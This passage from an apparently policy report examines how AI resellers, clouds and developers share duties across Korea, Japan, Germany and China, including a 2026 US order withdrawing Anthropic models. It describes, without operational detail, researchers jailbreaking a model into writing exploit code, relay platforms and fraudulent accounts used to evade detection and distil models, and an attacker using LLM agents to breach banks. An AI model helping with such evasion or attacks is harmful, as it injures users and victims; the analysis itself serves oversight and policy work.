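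Samsung SDS also has not explained who handles complaints about wrong answers. Suppose ChatGPT gives a Hanatour employee outdated visa rules and border officers turn a traveller away. Samsung SDS could help Hanatour find the conversation and rewrite its instructions to the model, but only OpenAI could correct the model. Whether OpenAI has to investigate depends on its reseller agreement with Samsung SDS, which neither company has published.

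### SoftBank's joint venture in Japan

OpenAI owns half of SB OAI Japan, its local seller in Japan, and two SoftBank companies own the other half. SoftBank (2025) announced the venture's launch in November 2025. Its product, Crystal intelligence, combines OpenAI's business products with installation and support for Japanese companies.

The venture provides services along with the subscription. Under the plan in SoftBank's *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026), its engineers work alongside each customer's staff, connect AI agents to the company's data and systems, and help design the security and governance. In February, SoftBank was testing the product internally and planned a wider rollout within the year. ABC News' *Japan's tech business SoftBank rolls out OpenAI 'patches' against cyberattacks* (2026) reported that SoftBank also launched a service in June that uses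 OpenAI's technology against cyberattacks.

This hands-on work gives the venture more responsibility than a reseller has. If an agent deletes an insurer's claim files, the venture's engineers may have given it permission to do so without requiring a person to approve each deletion. The venture would then be at least partly at fault, even if OpenAI's model made the bad decision.

Owning half of SB OAI Japan does not make OpenAI liable for the venture's debts. The venture is a *godo kaisha*, a type of company that normally protects its owners as an American limited liability company does. An injured customer could sue the venture in Tokyo but would need separate grounds for a claim against OpenAI. The two announcements do not disclose who runs the model, where Crystal intelligence stores customers' data, or who handles complaints.

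### SAP and Delos Cloud in Germany

Under the German plan, local companies would run more of the system. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that they planned to launch in 2026 (SAP, 2025). It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP planned to expand Delos's infrastructure to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

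According to Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024), Delos owns the platform's infrastructure, is responsible for running it and licenses its products. Arvato Systems handles daily operations, and Microsoft supplies the technology. Germany's cybersecurity agency requires all public administration data to stay in the country, and secrecy rules require a German operating company with security-vetted German staff.

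Those contracts predate the OpenAI deal by a year, so they do not establish who controls OpenAI's models. SAP's announcement leaves out whether Delos receives a copy of the weights, who maintains the filters, and who can switch a model off. Arvato Systems' *Delos Cloud & OpenAI* (2025) lists incident handling among the benefits for public authorities, but it is a sales article and does not name the company that would handle incidents.

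A ministry might also hire a consultancy to move its systems to Delos. Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026) describes a partnership under which Sopra Steria offers this service. If an AI assistant then gave citizens wrong advice about benefits, the ministry might have to question Sopra Steria, Delos, Arvato, SAP, Microsoft and OpenAI to find the cause.

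### 21Vianet in China

Microsoft's Azure cloud in China is the clearest case of a local company running an American system. China grants the necessary telecommunications permits only to companies with less than 50 percent foreign investment. Microsoft therefore licenses its technology to a subsidiary of 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company now called VNET, which has operated Azure there since 2014. The Chinese cloud is physically separate from Microsoft's other clouds. Customers contract with 21Vianet, pay it and call it for support. If 21Vianet needs Microsoft's help with a fault, it can give Microsoft's engineers temporary access and supervise them.

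21Vianet's cloud has included Microsoft's own AI services, such as speech recognition and translation. The arrangement is a weaker precedent for OpenAI's models, because Microsoft said in 2024 that eligible customers in China could use those models through data centres outside the mainland, which 21Vianet does not run.

If a translation model on the Chinese cloud garbled medical instructions, 21Vianet could switch it off and warn every customer, but it would need a corrected model from Microsoft. Neither company publishes how quickly Microsoft must provide one.

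| | Samsung SDS | SB OAI Japan | Delos Cloud | 21Vianet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | OpenAI, almost certainly | Not disclosed | Delos and Arvato run the platform; control of the model is not disclosed | 21Vianet, for the AI services on its cloud |
| Who holds the data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Delos, in Germany | 21Vianet, in China |
| Who supports customers | Samsung SDS | The venture's engineers | Delos and its partners | 21Vianet |
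| Who adapts the service | Samsung SDS, through consulting and custom applications | The venture, with agents for Japanese businesses | SAP, OpenAI and Microsoft, with applications for public bodies | Microsoft builds it; 21Vianet holds the Chinese permits |
| Who handles complaints about answers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 21Vianet is the customer's first contact; Microsoft's part is not disclosed |

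### South Korea's AI Basic Act

A law can assign some of the responsibilities that private contracts don't cover. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The Act divides AI businesses into developers, which create and supply AI, and businesses that use a developer's AI in their own products or services. A person or company that only receives the finished product is a user.

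Both kinds of business must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI, and must label what it generates. AI is "high-impact" if it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in a listed field such as health care, hiring or lending. Both must also manage the risks of high-impact AI, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. If the developer has already taken these steps, a business that receives the system can rely on them, provided that it does not significantly change what the system does.

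For the most powerful systems, the Act also requires a business to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply to systems that reach a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and meet other conditions. The ministry said in January that no existing model met all the conditions, but some models released since then may meet them.

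Samsung SDS counts as a business that uses AI when it builds a product on OpenAI's API, such as a claims assistant for an insurer. Its status is less clear when it only resells ChatGPT Enterprise, because OpenAI provides that service and Samsung SDS arguably supplies no AI service of its own. Under the rule on relying on a developer, Samsung SDS does not have to repeat OpenAI's work, but it has little means of checking whether OpenAI did that work properly.

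### When a foreign company needs a Korean representative

A foreign AI business with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a representative there once it is large enough. There are three main thresholds, and a company needs to meet only one:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue of 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services in the previous year
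- an average of one million daily users in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year

Korean press reports in January named OpenAI and Google as large enough to be covered. A young developer of an open-weight model could more easily fall below all three thresholds, because it earns nothing from Korean companies that run its weights themselves.

OpenAI also has a Korean office, whose general manager welcomed the agreement with Samsung SDS. The Act does not clearly settle whether a subsidiary's office counts as the parent's own. South Korea's privacy law handles this better. Since October 2025, a foreign company that must have a privacy representative and controls a Korean subsidiary has had to appoint that subsidiary, so it cannot appoint an outside firm that does little more than forward letters.

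The representative under the AI Basic Act submits the safety results for the most powerful systems, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures required for high-impact systems. That support includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

A business can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users about generative or high-impact AI, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003 percent of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3 percent for breaking its model rules. An order to stop would worry OpenAI much more than the fine. The Korean ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or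 serious violations of rights.

### Whether a reseller could be the representative

Samsung SDS could probably serve as OpenAI's domestic representative under South Korea's AI Basic Act if OpenAI needed one. The Act requires a written appointment and an address or office in South Korea, and it does not exclude resellers. If Samsung SDS then failed to submit OpenAI's safety results, the Act would treat the failure as OpenAI's. Samsung SDS would not become liable for injuries merely by accepting the appointment, whereas an EU representative can be liable for a defective product.

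Checking the documents would be the difficult part. A reseller knows how its customers use ChatGPT but has never seen the training records, so it would need a contract that obliges OpenAI to answer its questions. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it earns money from subscriptions and a serious problem could stop sales. A law firm would not have that conflict but would know less about how the product fails in a Korean company.

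The developer's own subsidiary is usually the better choice of representative, since its staff can get answers from head office. A reseller makes more sense if the developer has no employees in the country and their contract gives the reseller access to the necessary records. In either case, the representative's job does not include answering complaints from the public or warning customers about an incident.

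### Japan's lighter approach

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines and does not require foreign developers to appoint a representative. It calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give advice. When Grok was producing sexual images of real people in January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards.

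The government's voluntary AI guidelines give more detailed advice. They distinguish developers, providers that build AI into a service, and business users. SB OAI Japan would be a provider. Under the guidelines, providers should explain a system's risks to their customers and keep watching for new weaknesses. The economy ministry also published a checklist for AI contracts in February 2025, which helps customers see, for example, how a supplier may use their data.

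Some older Japanese laws require a local contact. A foreign company that continuously does business in Japan must appoint a representative there and register. Many technology companies ignored this rule until the government pressed them in 2022. Google, Meta and Microsoft then registered. Since December 2025, foreign companies that sell certain electrical, gas and consumer goods directly to Japanese consumers have also needed a domestic administrator for product safety, but this requirement does not cover chatbots.

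Japan's approach depends on the company having something to lose there. SoftBank works with the Japanese government on many matters and would be unlikely to ignore its advice, but a developer with no Japanese partner could ignore it with few consequences. Compensation is a problem in both Japan and South Korea, since their product liability laws cover physical goods. Someone injured by a chatbot's advice would probably have to prove that the local seller or the developer was careless.

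### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, an American developer obeyed its own government, and customers everywhere lost access to its product. This differs from the concern so far, which has been that a foreign developer will ignore the customer's government.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department. According to Fortune (2026), the order used export controls and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

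The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

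A better identity check might have kept the models available to Americans, but it would hardly have helped a seller in Seoul or Tokyo, because almost all of that seller's customers are foreign nationals under American law.

### How cloud customers learned of it

AWS told customers on its status page that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions", and that other Claude models still worked. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives the notice's time as 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Anthropic received the order. That was 10:26 on Saturday morning in Seoul and 03:26 in Berlin.

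Both copies file the notice under AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia, though it applied everywhere, so a customer elsewhere that followed only its own region's status could have missed it. Of the two monitoring services, IsDown labelled the outage minor and Pingoru labelled it major.

When AWS (2026) launched Fable 5, it advertised that Bedrock would keep customers' data within AWS and let them choose the region where it stayed. These features protected data but did nothing to keep the model available. A company in Munich could have kept all its prompts in Germany and still lost access to Fable 5 on the same night as everyone else.

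The order did not affect OpenAI's models, so Samsung SDS could keep selling ChatGPT. But Anthropic was building a network of foreign partners. Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark* reported that Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 18 June and made deals with Samsung SDS and LG CNS, another Korean IT company. If so, the two companies became partners while they could not use Anthropic's best models. Anthropic also has a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that will build Claude products for banks and hospitals. Under an order like June's, Tata's engineers could not sell the affected model or use it to repair a customer's application.

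### A flaw that a cloud company found

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud sold Fable, had found the weakness that led to the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got past the safeguards with prompts that led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit that vulnerability. Anthropic does not explain how the researchers' report reached the government.

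Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government may have known something it did not share. But if the result is right, the order cut foreign companies off from an American model while a Chinese model with the same ability remained available.

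The episode also weakens the argument that cloud companies cannot test other developers' models. Amazon found something in a closed model that had apparently gone undetected in thousands of hours of pre-release testing. But there was no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them, and how easy they are to discover. The scale could help a local seller decide whether to warn its customers, provided the seller receives the rating.

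### How access returned

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the large clouds "as quickly as possible". A test in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from a Japanese site for developers, found it working on Bedrock the same day.

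Fable returned to customers with a new filter trained by Anthropic. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. A local seller whose software depended on Fable therefore had reason to test again before switching Fable back on.

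Anthropic's commitments mostly concern the American government. They include earlier access for government testers and prompt warnings to officials about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic did not promise foreign customers and sellers notice before another withdrawal.

OpenAI's partners could face something similar. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, and described the American rules as ad hoc. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for sudden withdrawals, either by using open models they can own or by avoiding the newest models.

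### Whether a local copy would survive an order

A copy of a closed model in a German data centre would be harder for the US government to switch off, but using it might be no more lawful. American export rules can cover American software wherever it is. If Delos held OpenAI's weights and an order like June's applied to them, Delos might keep running the model while OpenAI and Microsoft faced penalties for helping it.

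Staffing would be a particular problem because German rules require vetted German employees to operate the platform, and a ban on foreign nationals would exclude them. SAP advertises its sovereign cloud as "without compromise". The arrangement protects data from leaving Germany and may well keep ordinary office software running through a dispute, but SAP cannot guarantee that the American government will permit the use of an American model.

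Published open weights are safer in this respect because they generally fall outside those rules. A seller in Seoul could keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute. The seller would then host the model itself and take on all the testing and filtering that OpenAI or Anthropic had done before.

### What a seller owes when the model disappears

Contracts often let a supplier suspend a service when the law requires it, as AWS's terms do. Where the contract does not cover this, South Korea, Japan and Germany apply a similar general rule. If performance becomes impossible and neither side is at fault, the customer does not have to pay for what it did not receive, but it cannot claim its other losses.

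Suppose a Korean insurer pays a local seller 120 million won a year for an assistant built on Fable and loses access to it for 19 days. A refund for those days would be about 6.2 million won. If the insurer spent 80 million won on temporary staff to read claims by hand, the refund would cover less than a tenth of that cost. The insurer could recover the rest only if the seller had promised to keep the service running or had made the damage worse, for instance by failing to pass on a warning.

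Even the refund may depend on how the contract describes the product. A customer that bought access to Fable 5 did not get what it paid for in those 19 days, but one that bought "an AI assistant" may have to accept Opus 4.8, which was still available. Sellers will prefer the vaguer description, so a careful customer should insist that the contract name the model and a substitute.

It would be unreasonable to make a local seller cover everyone's losses from a US government order. Samsung SDS could not have prevented such an order and might lose many customers at once, but it can prepare for one at modest cost. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to find every tool that could send requests to a restricted model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version, and to record when they stopped using the model and what replaced it. Many customers would struggle to do this, but the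 seller that built their applications may already have a list of those tools.

The seller should therefore contact affected customers directly, at any hour, rather than rely on a notice on a cloud company's status page. It should test a substitute for important uses in advance, because a hospital or bank may need to run its own checks before switching. It should refund unused fees without being asked and let customers leave if the outage continues. A company that charges extra for a "sovereign" service should also tell customers, before they sign, which foreign companies and governments could still take the model away.

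## Unauthorised resale of American models in China

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supports users in mainland China, so a business in Shanghai cannot buy ChatGPT from a licensed local seller, as one in Seoul can. Many people in mainland China still use ChatGPT and Claude through relay platforms, also called transfer stations, which resell access without the developers' authorisation. A relay platform has accounts with the developer that appear to belong to customers in permitted countries. It sends each user's request through one of these accounts, passes back the answer and takes payment in yuan.

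Resellers operate quite openly. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. In June 2026, China Newsweek reported that short-video sites were carrying many adverts in which promoters called running a relay server the most profitable small business of the year. The size of the trade is uncertain. Markovic (2026) reports more than 10,800 relay servers, but the article's headline is *80,000 relay servers help users in China*.

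Access through unauthorised relays can cost as little as a tenth of the official price. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some relays save money by sharing one subscription among many users. Others may use stolen payment cards, substitute a cheaper model, or sell records of what their users typed, though Qian could not verify how common the sale of records is.

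### What each duty loses

A relay platform weakens all four of an AI supplier's main duties.

| Duty | Buying from the developer | Buying through a relay platform |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer has tested the model it serves | The user cannot tell whether that model is the one answering |
| Safeguards | The developer can filter requests and suspend the user | Filters still work on requests that reach the developer, but it can suspend only the relay's account |
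| Incident response | The developer has logs and can contact the user | Only the relay can connect a request to a user, and the developer's warnings go to the relay |
| Compensation | The user has a contract, usually with a low cap | The user has no contract with the developer, and the seller may be anonymous |

Relays make it harder for developers to detect and stop misuse. A relay may send hundreds of people's requests through one account and spread one person's requests across many, so a developer that looks for suspicious behaviour in a single account sees a mixture of different people's requests. If the developer suspends the account, the relay can replace it, and the person who misused the model loses nothing. Qian points out that a terrorist could hide behind a relay as easily as a student can.

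Suppose a programmer in Chengdu uses Claude through a relay, and Claude deletes a client's database. The programmer needs the logs to find out whether the model, the relay or a careless instruction was to blame. The relay may have a full record but is unlikely to help with a complaint that could expose it. Anthropic may also have a record, but under someone else's name, and the programmer would have to admit to breaking Anthropic's regional rules to request it.

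### Whether the advertised model answers

Researchers at CISPA, a German computer security institute, tested whether such sellers provide the models they advertise. Their paper, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), identified 17 unauthorised services by searching the code behind academic papers, and found that 187 papers had used them. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and only one of the 17 had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the CISPA team finished writing.

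The team tested three of the services in depth, comparing the eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models they claimed to sell with the official versions. It did not test Claude. In one test, the researchers sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models to identify the underlying model. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.83 percent) failed, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" answered like a small version of Qwen, and two services' "GPT-5" most resembled a small open-weight model from Zhipu.

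Errors in the method probably don't explain so many failures, since it wrongly flagged only 3 percent of honest cases when the researchers tested it on models whose identity they knew. But some of the failures don't look like fraud. In four of the 11, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash. A seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that swap.

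On a set of medical exam questions, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly, compared with about 37 percent for the version sold by each of the three services. A clinic that relied on one of these services would have got bad answers, whatever the reason for the gap. All three services had passed the identity test for that model, so they may have been using the real Gemini with settings that cut short its reasoning or its answers, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

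The resold models were sometimes less harmful than the official versions and sometimes more. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under one jailbreak, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. Under another jailbreak, one service's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official version. Users cannot assume that a developer's published safety results apply to resold versions of its models. The three services, found through academic code, are a small sample of the trade, and any of them could change its models at any time.

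### The advisory of 8 September

American officials worry mainly about distillation, which is training one AI model on another's answers. Distillation is often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026). The dispute is over Chinese developers that allegedly distilled American models without permission.

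On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns since at least late 2024. American cloud providers and businesses use models from several of these companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

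The agencies say the American models can be reached through relay platforms, cloud providers and aggregators. Relay platforms get around regional limits and make requests hard to trace. Aggregators sell many companies' models through one connection and, according to the agencies, automatically obscure information about the user. The six companies allegedly spread their requests across these routes and switched automatically when one was blocked, so that no single seller saw the whole campaign.

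Unauthorised access is hard to detect without comparing many accounts. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach alone.

The agencies therefore want developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share information and look for connected activity. They also advise developers to watch for unusual accounts and subtly alter the answers their models give suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky for honest users. If a developer wrongly suspected a hospital that bought access through an authorised reseller, the hospital would get worse answers and neither it nor the reseller would know why.

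Some of the agencies' claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and both American models came out after the middle of that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period given. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, although that might be long enough for the last stages of training. These problems are a reason for caution about the claims against each company, but they do not disprove the broader accusation.

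### The replies from China

Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide, and that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on these grounds. It also complained that some American developers impose unfair terms on users, including "broad geographic restrictions".

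The ministry's argument about the law has some merit. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American developers had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American companies disagree about how to respond. In July, Nvidia published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, asking policymakers to address unlawful extraction with targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Microsoft and Hugging Face distribute Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

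### What Chinese law asks of a relay

China also restricts foreign AI services, which makes the complaint about geographic restrictions odd. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in China, including through an API. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies block a service offered from abroad if it breaks Chinese law. Anthropic therefore could not open Claude to the Chinese public just by dropping its own ban. American companies more often work through a licensed Chinese operator, as Microsoft does with 21Vianet.

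The measures also require providers to protect what users type, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal output. A relay platform that sells to the public counts as a provider, so on paper it owes its users many of the protections they lose by not dealing with the developer. These duties go further than what the EU AI Act requires of a company that only hosts a general-purpose model, but they are of little use when nobody can identify the seller. Many small relays never register, and Qian wrote in May that the Chinese government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.

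On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned that some relays operated without proper qualifications, kept users' data without adequate encryption, and might leak or sell it. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the ministry was also concerned about unauthorised transfers of data abroad. The ministry accepted that some relay services were legitimate and advised developers to use authorised platforms. In August there were reports of police questioning people in the trade and of relay platforms closing.

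In November, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) reported that resellers were still advertising openly and that the market was still growing.

The United States opposes relay platforms because it wants to keep Chinese developers from copying its best models, while China opposes them because it wants to keep its citizens' data away from unregistered sellers and foreign servers. Closing a relay serves both aims but does little for anyone the service has harmed. Chinese police who seize a relay's records can learn who used Claude and what they typed, but they have no obvious reason to tell Anthropic, which would need that information to investigate misuse.

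### Lawful sales in Singapore

Some large Chinese companies can buy American models without a relay. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two American companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supply AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases, and the sales are legal. Google defended the sales by pointing to its "strong protections", according to *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026).

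Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it does not support, such as China, wherever the customer itself operates. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary can buy models from OpenAI and Google, but this rule prevents it from buying Anthropic's.

A lawful sale is much better for incident response than a relay because OpenAI knows whom to warn about a flaw, whom to question about misuse and whose account to close. However, the subsidiary's staff might share their access with colleagues in Hangzhou, which OpenAI could find hard to detect.

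Anthropic's ban closes this route but may not keep a determined company out. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (quoted in Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The American agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling both Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. If they are right, Alibaba was able to distil models from Anthropic, which bans its subsidiaries, as well as from OpenAI, which sells to them.

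An ownership limit can also be hard to apply. If a Chinese company owns 80 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a start-up in Singapore, multiplying the two stakes gives it an indirect share of 48 percent, just below a 50 percent limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so a seller concerned with who can give the start-up orders should count it as Chinese-controlled. The same limit would deny access to a company 51 percent owned by a passive Chinese investor, even if the investor had never asked to see its work.

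### How far a seller should check

An authorised cloud or reseller signs the contract and takes the payment, so it is well placed to identify its customers. Identity checks cannot end the relay trade, but they can stop relays from buying access through authorised sellers and give investigators a name when something goes wrong. Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to go after the resellers. Uren is more doubtful, because many kinds of customers pay for relays and would keep them in business even if AI companies stopped using them.

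In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. This check establishes who opened an account but not who later sends requests through it. According to Qian, some account suppliers recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks, and criminals can later use those people's faces and documents for fraud. Honest users must also trust another company with sensitive data, and some have no suitable document.

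For business customers, ownership and resale matter more than faces. The seller should check more closely as the risk rises:

| Customer | What the seller should check |
|---|---|
| A person or small firm with ordinary use | Name, country and payment details |
| A company buying access for many staff | Its registration, its majority owner and anyone else who controls it |
| A company that will resell access or build it into a product | All of the above, what it will sell and where, and whether it can identify its own customers |
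| Anyone seeking a model with dangerous cyber or biology skills | The actual users and their purpose, with further checks if either changes |

The first two checks are cheap, since many countries have public company registers. The third would extend existing terms, such as those Anthropic sets for Claude customers on Bedrock. A reseller should make the same demands of the companies it supplies, and require them to keep customer records and answer questions quickly after an incident. It should not have to investigate every final user itself, which would be expensive and would give one company a list of all the others' customers.

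Sellers should be equally careful about what they share with each other. Account details, payment information and technical signs of a relay are usually enough to connect suspicious accounts. Prompts are far more sensitive, so a seller should share them only when it has specific evidence of serious misuse or when the law requires it.

If every large seller used the same list of suspicious accounts, one mistaken entry could cut a legitimate customer off from all the leading American models at once. A university whose students share one connection might look like a relay, and so might a translation agency that suddenly wins a large contract. Unless the danger is urgent, a seller should look at the evidence itself before blocking a customer because of another company's warning. It should also tell the customer the reason in general terms and have a person review any appeal.

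## One incident, four ways to divide the duties

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used AI to break into several South Korean banks and steal customers' data. The best evidence of how the attacker did it comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike, an American security company, found servers that the attacker had used and read the files left open on them.

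The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free Chinese program that relies on a language model to find weaknesses in a computer system and try to exploit them. The attacker's copy mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, as Coker (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

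Shinhan Bank lost the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Yegaram Savings Bank, a smaller lender, reported about 40,000. In all, the attacks exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

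The attacker's identity is still unverified. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and in early October the police had not ruled out an organised group. It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the attacks. The authorities told financial companies to check systems exposed to the internet for missing or weak access controls, and the head of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response to AI attacks had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Better ordinary security might have stopped some of the attacks, whatever model the attacker used.

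### Whether a host could have stopped the attack

CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). If so, at least two companies handled the attacker's requests: the reseller and the company that hosted the model. Nobody has publicly identified the host.

A host that monitored its service could probably have noticed a long series of automated requests to probe bank systems. It would have had more trouble telling this attack from a security firm's authorised tests, because a bank's permission does not appear in the prompt. A host could ask any account that sends many such requests for proof of permission, but here its customer was probably the reseller, not the attacker.

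Suspending the account would have delayed the attacker but probably not ended the campaign. The attacker was already using three models, and anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it without a host. Warning the banks might have achieved more, since a bank that knew which systems the attacker was probing could have taken them offline.

ARTEX's developer faced the same limit. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reported that the developer stopped releasing public versions after the attacks. English and Korean versions that other people had adapted from the code remained available. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another group that had used ARTEX with DeepSeek against several high-value targets.

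The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee present the Korean breaches as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The attacker also used two American products, Grok and Claude Code, so rules for Chinese models alone would have covered only part of the attack.

### An invented incident

In the Korean breaches, a criminal misused models that worked as intended. Dividing the duties is harder when the model is faulty and its users have done nothing wrong. The following incident is invented, but each part resembles an existing arrangement.

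- **The developer**, in Hangzhou, trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. It has no office or representative in the EU or South Korea.
- **The cloud company**, which is American, serves the unmodified model from a data centre in Frankfurt run by its German subsidiary. Its contract caps its liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months.
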